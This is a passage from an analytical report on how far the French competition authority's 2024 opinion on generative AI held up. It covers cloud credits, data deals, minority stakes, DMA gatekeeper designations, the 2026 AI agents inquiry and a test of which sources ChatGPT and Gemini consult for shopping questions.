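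Since then, the largest training runs have grown far beyond either estimate. Later in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI started using a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the biggest clusters have become larger still. But better methods have also let developers train capable models with less computing. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in under two months, not counting its earlier research and experiments. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so a model's size is no longer a good guide to the computing it needs. At the end of 2024, a cluster close in size to the one the first respondent described could still produce a strong model, though it was much too small for the largest training runs.

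## How far the evidence bore out the opening concerns

In opinion 24-A-05, issued on 28 June 2024, the Autorité kept nearly all of its opening concerns and described them as risks, but the evidence for them was uneven. It was strongest on cloud providers, whose offers to start-ups were public, and weakest on skilled staff.

| Opening concern | What the Autorité reported in June 2024 | Quality of the evidence |
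|---|---|---|
| Computing power | GPUs are essential and scarce, and cloud lock-in seems to be intensifying | Good on the practices, thin on their effects |
| Data | Respondents feared scarcity, exclusive deals and refusals of access | Mostly fears about what companies could do |
| Skilled staff | Respondents had no particular concern about restrictions on hiring | Weak |
| Power of integrated companies | Clear advantages, but too early to define markets or settle who has market power | Good on the advantages, no finding of dominance |
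| Minority stakes | Many respondents were worried, but authorities lacked information about the deals | The investments are public, but many of their terms are not |

### Computing power and the cloud

The inquiry confirmed that developers depend on GPUs and that most have to rent them. The Autorité de la concurrence had much less evidence about the conduct of chip makers. It relied on France Digitale's warnings and on complaints about Nvidia's software and investments, and noted that its investigators were already looking at graphics cards. It mentioned only briefly, in its recommendations, that respondents expected access to computing power to become less of a problem as competition between chip makers grew.

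The evidence on cloud credits is more solid. Google offered AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups. Amazon offered selected start-ups up to $100,000, and up to $300,000 more if they used its own AI chips. Microsoft offered up to $150,000.

These sums would cover little training. At the H100 price that one respondent quoted, Google's offer would buy about ten chips, far fewer than a leading model needs. Renting chips would provide more computing power for the same money, but still not enough to train such a model. Credits therefore probably matter most to start-ups that adapt an existing model, and any lock-in would mostly affect them.

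The Autorité also described technical lock-in. Some cloud providers sell automated tools for building or adapting a model, but the customer never receives the model and can run it only on that provider's infrastructure. A customer who wants to leave has to start again.

The providers had the means to lock customers in, but we don't know how often it happened. The Autorité gave no figures on how many start-ups stayed with a provider after their credits ran out, or how many wanted to leave and could not. We would also expect bigger offers if providers were competing hard for new customers.

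### Data

France Digitale had warned of refusals of access and exclusive deals. Respondents also worried that public data would run short as models grew, which would make the private data of a few companies more valuable.

The Autorité took seriously the idea that a rich company could pay publishers more than smaller developers could afford. But it pointed out that a publisher can sell its archive to more than one developer, perhaps at different prices. In June 2024 it knew of no press publisher that had signed with several developers at different prices.

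Some publishers have since signed with more than one developer. Le Monde and Prisma Media made deals with OpenAI in March 2024, and the Autorité de la concurrence reports that both groups later signed with Meta. Mistral AI signed with the news agency Agence France-Presse in January 2025. OpenAI has therefore not shut its rivals out of these publishers' content, although a small developer may still be unable to afford it.

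The only conduct the Autorité had established was Google's use of press content for its chatbot. Google had not kept that content from rivals, so the case does little to support the concern about access to data.

### Skilled staff, collusion and market power

In February the Autorité had worried about high salaries, which are not illegal. In June it gave more attention to practices that might be illegal, such as agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff. It also raised the hiring of whole teams, as when Microsoft recruited most of the 70 people at the start-up Inflection. There was fair reason to keep watching this practice, because it could give a company much of the benefit of a takeover. But respondents were not particularly concerned, and the Autorité gave no French example from AI.

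Almost no respondents had raised collusion, but the Autorité de la concurrence still called for vigilance and cited Samsung, which had banned staff from using ChatGPT after some uploaded sensitive code. This is a weak example, because a leak is very different from competitors coordinating their prices. In 2026 several companies raised the risk that shopping agents would learn to coordinate prices. The Autorité replied that agents were not yet autonomous enough for this to be realistic.

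The Autorité reached no firm conclusion on market power, but said that the big companies' advantages "create the conditions for strong concentration, to their benefit". This is a forecast and does not confirm the launch statement's assumptions about their existing power.

### Minority stakes, from the launch to proposal 10

When it launched the inquiry, the Autorité raised the concern that minority stakes can escape merger control, and it later recommended a specific change to an EU form to address this. One respondent feared that an investor's cloud platform could become the only place to get a start-up's model. Another thought that a cloud provider could learn about its competitors' plans from how those competitors used its partner's model.

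In the opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence accepted that large companies' investments in AI developers are essential to the sector, because few companies can pay for the computing required. It also explained how a stake can harm competition without giving the investor control. An investor that earns money from a rival's success has less reason to compete with it, and may use the rival's model instead of developing its own. It may also see confidential information. Coordination becomes easier when one company invests in several developers, as Microsoft did in OpenAI and Mistral AI, or when several large companies invest in the same one, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic.

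Authorities already had legal tools to review investments in AI companies. Merger control applies if a stake gives the investor decisive influence over the company's strategy and the company's revenues are high enough. Otherwise, an authority can still examine the deal afterwards as a possible abuse of dominance or anticompetitive agreement.

The Autorité thought that authorities often lacked information. It noted that Microsoft, despite having no formal power to decide, had been involved in the changes to OpenAI's governance in November 2023. Germany's competition authority had concluded that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI amounted to a merger, but that its link to Germany was too weak for national merger control to apply.

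Under Article 14 of the DMA, gatekeepers must tell the Commission about mergers they plan in the digital sector. In Proposal 10, the Autorité suggested adding a question to the notification form about minority stakes in the same sector as the company being bought. The Commission could do this without new legislation.

The question would come up only when a gatekeeper was already reporting a merger, so a company that bought only minority stakes, which was the original concern, would never have to fill in the form. The Autorité mentioned a stricter option, amending Article 14 so that gatekeepers must always report such stakes. The duty could start at about 20%, or at 5% if the investor also got a board seat or sensitive information. The Autorité did not include this option in its ten proposals.

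On the day the opinion came out, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The Commission therefore could not review the investment as a merger. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not take on merger cases from national authorities that had no power to review them. The Autorité had written that the issue would need reconsidering if the Court ruled this way.

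The best evidence on the deals came from the United States. The FTC had ordered companies to disclose the terms of their partnerships, and in January 2025 its staff reported that developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. This supports the French concern. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence was still calling for vigilance about stakes and partnerships, but its recommendations no longer included the change to the form.

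### The other nine proposals and what came of them

Most of the ten proposals need no new law. Three of the other nine are about applying existing rules:

- The Commission should consider making MaaS providers gatekeepers under the DMA.
- The DGCCRF, the French state's consumer protection and fair trading enforcer, should watch the use of cloud credits in AI when it applies the SREN law.
- The bodies that apply the EU's AI Act should make sure that it does not hold back small companies and that large ones do not misuse it.

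Another recommendation is that competition authorities stay vigilant and act quickly if needed. Three are about computing: more investment in European public supercomputers, paid access to them for companies, and criteria for how open the models trained on them should be. The last two are about data. Rights holders should vary their prices according to how developers use their content and offer it in bundles, and public and private bodies should release more data, especially in French.

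Many of the recommendations are to pay attention to, encourage or look into something, so it is hard to say when anyone has carried them out. The proposal on model-as-a-service (MaaS) is easier to check and probably the most important. The Autorité thought that cloud marketplaces were becoming the only way for developers to reach users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists cloud computing, but not MaaS, among the services it covers, and the Autorité argued that some marketplaces might count as cloud computing. It added that the European Commission could designate a company as a gatekeeper below the DMA's numerical thresholds after a market investigation.

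The Commission has since taken this route for cloud services. It opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查* (TMTPost), and on 25 June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The services do not meet the Act's criteria for users and revenue, but they are the two largest cloud services in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission's reasons included lock-in, high switching costs and the importance of AI tools in customers' choice of cloud.

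In early October, Dobler (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären* that the European Commission intended to designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers in November. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply, so the duties would take effect in 2027.

The Commission's preliminary view gives the Autorité de la concurrence part of what it wanted, although the Commission had its own reasons to act. The view does not settle whether the DMA covers model marketplaces. In July 2026 the Autorité welcomed it and again asked the Commission to consider designating these marketplaces. Google also runs one, but the preliminary view did not cover its cloud business.

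Progress elsewhere was mixed. The DGCCRF could hardly apply the rules on cloud credits while the decree was missing. In February 2025 the EU launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. There is no sign that the French proposal influenced it.

The Autorité had recommended acting quickly through interim measures, which can stop a practice while a case continues. Italy's competition authority used them against Meta in December 2025, over terms that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and the Commission did the same in June 2026. The French investigation of Nvidia has moved much more slowly.

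### Objections to the opinion

The opinion contains some support for light intervention. The Autorité de la concurrence listed 15 notable models released by 12 different companies between 8 February and 24 June 2024, which suggests that a few companies have not closed off the market. The best counterargument is that a market with many models can still depend on a few suppliers, since half of the 12 were already among the world's largest technology companies and three more (OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI) had taken money from such a company.

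Another objection is that so much of the opinion is about what companies could do. The Autorité replied that an opinion outlines potential risks and does not judge conduct. This is partly reasonable, and on MaaS it asked the Commission only to assess whether designation was possible. But the Autorité did not say what evidence would show that the risks had not materialised, as an authority that relies on hypothetical risks should.

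One could also argue that the proposals were too mild. If the sector was heading for strong concentration, asking authorities to "remain vigilant" was a weak response. The Autorité thought that existing tools were adequate and noted that it had often decided on interim measures in less than six months. Interim measures are much faster than passing a new law, but they only help if an authority opens a case.

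### What the 2024 scope left out

The Autorité has since returned to several subjects that it treated briefly or left aside in 2024, including energy. It warned in the 2024 opinion that energy costs could become a new barrier to entry, and on 17 December 2025 it published a full study of the competition issues raised by AI's energy use and environmental impact. The general rapporteur gave the example of data centre operators reserving too much grid capacity, which suggests that electricity could become a bottleneck in the same way as chips.

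The larger gap was in downstream markets. On 8 January 2026 the Autorité opened an inquiry into AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. It consulted from 29 January to 6 March, received about 40 replies and issued opinion 26-A-05 on 17 July. The International Center for Law & Economics, which responded to the consultation, wrote that assistants and agents "increasingly mediate users' online activity".

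The Autorité de la concurrence found that it is easier to start offering an agent than to train a model, because a newcomer can use someone else's model. Growing is harder, because Microsoft can put Copilot into Office, Google can put Gemini into Android and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp, while a newcomer has to find users one by one. The cautious optimism Cœuré expressed in April 2024 about downstream competition was therefore right about entry but less so about growth.

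The Autorité also found that models were performing more alike, and that running them can cost far more than training them. Agents add to the running costs, since some of their tasks may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary task. The 2024 inquiry sensibly concentrated on what it takes to train a model, but by 2026 reaching users and paying to run models for them mattered at least as much.

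*AI agents*, the Autorité's English summary of its opinion, states that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the market. The Autorité's press slides, *Le fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d'intelligence artificielle* (2026), give the same share. Neither document mentions that this is a worldwide estimate for May 2026 by the data company Sensor Tower. The Autorité took the estimate from a news article, and it does not measure the French market.

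Three companies hold 84% between them, which is close to the outcome Cœuré had said he could not accept. But two of the three are newcomers, and the Autorité acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had become major players without controlling the whole chain. This counts against the fear that the companies that owned the inputs would win, but it is only partly reassuring because both newcomers have taken investment from large cloud companies and buy computing from them.

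The Autorité's inquiries still do not cover search, which Carugati had wanted authorities to watch closely. The Autorité excluded the relationship between AI agents and search engines from the 2026 inquiry.

### The shopping test

In the agents inquiry, the Autorité also ran its own test, putting 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini between 20 and 30 May 2026 with web search switched on. Of these, 350 were opening questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. In the other 200, which were follow-ups on electronics and appliances, it asked for offers with prices from French retailers. It generated the questions automatically and then checked them by hand.

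ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87% of the opening questions but cited it only twice. Gemini consulted YouTube most often for the opening questions and Idealo, a price comparison site, most often for the follow-ups. Reddit was not among the ten sites Gemini consulted most, even though Google had agreed to pay about $60 million a year for Reddit's data. A data deal alone therefore does not explain which sources an assistant uses.

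The Autorité de la concurrence warned that the results are not statistically significant and only illustrate how the assistants behave. It also reported that ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 49% of the follow-up questions, but it seems to have divided 171 consultations by the 350 opening questions instead of the 200 follow-ups. If so, the correct figure is about 86%, and ChatGPT relied on Reddit almost as much for the follow-ups as for the opening questions.

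Outsiders can make this sort of check because the Autorité published its data and code. They cannot do the same with the replies to its consultations, which are confidential. The test also records which sites the assistants consulted across hundreds of questions, which a retailer that fears becoming invisible could not easily show in a consultation reply.

The test gives little evidence of why an assistant uses one source rather than another. The Autorité also tested the two companies' developer interfaces rather than the versions that shoppers use, and it noted that Gemini's web version seems to draw on more of Google's own services. Repeating the test on the consumer versions would give much better evidence of whether Google favours its own services.
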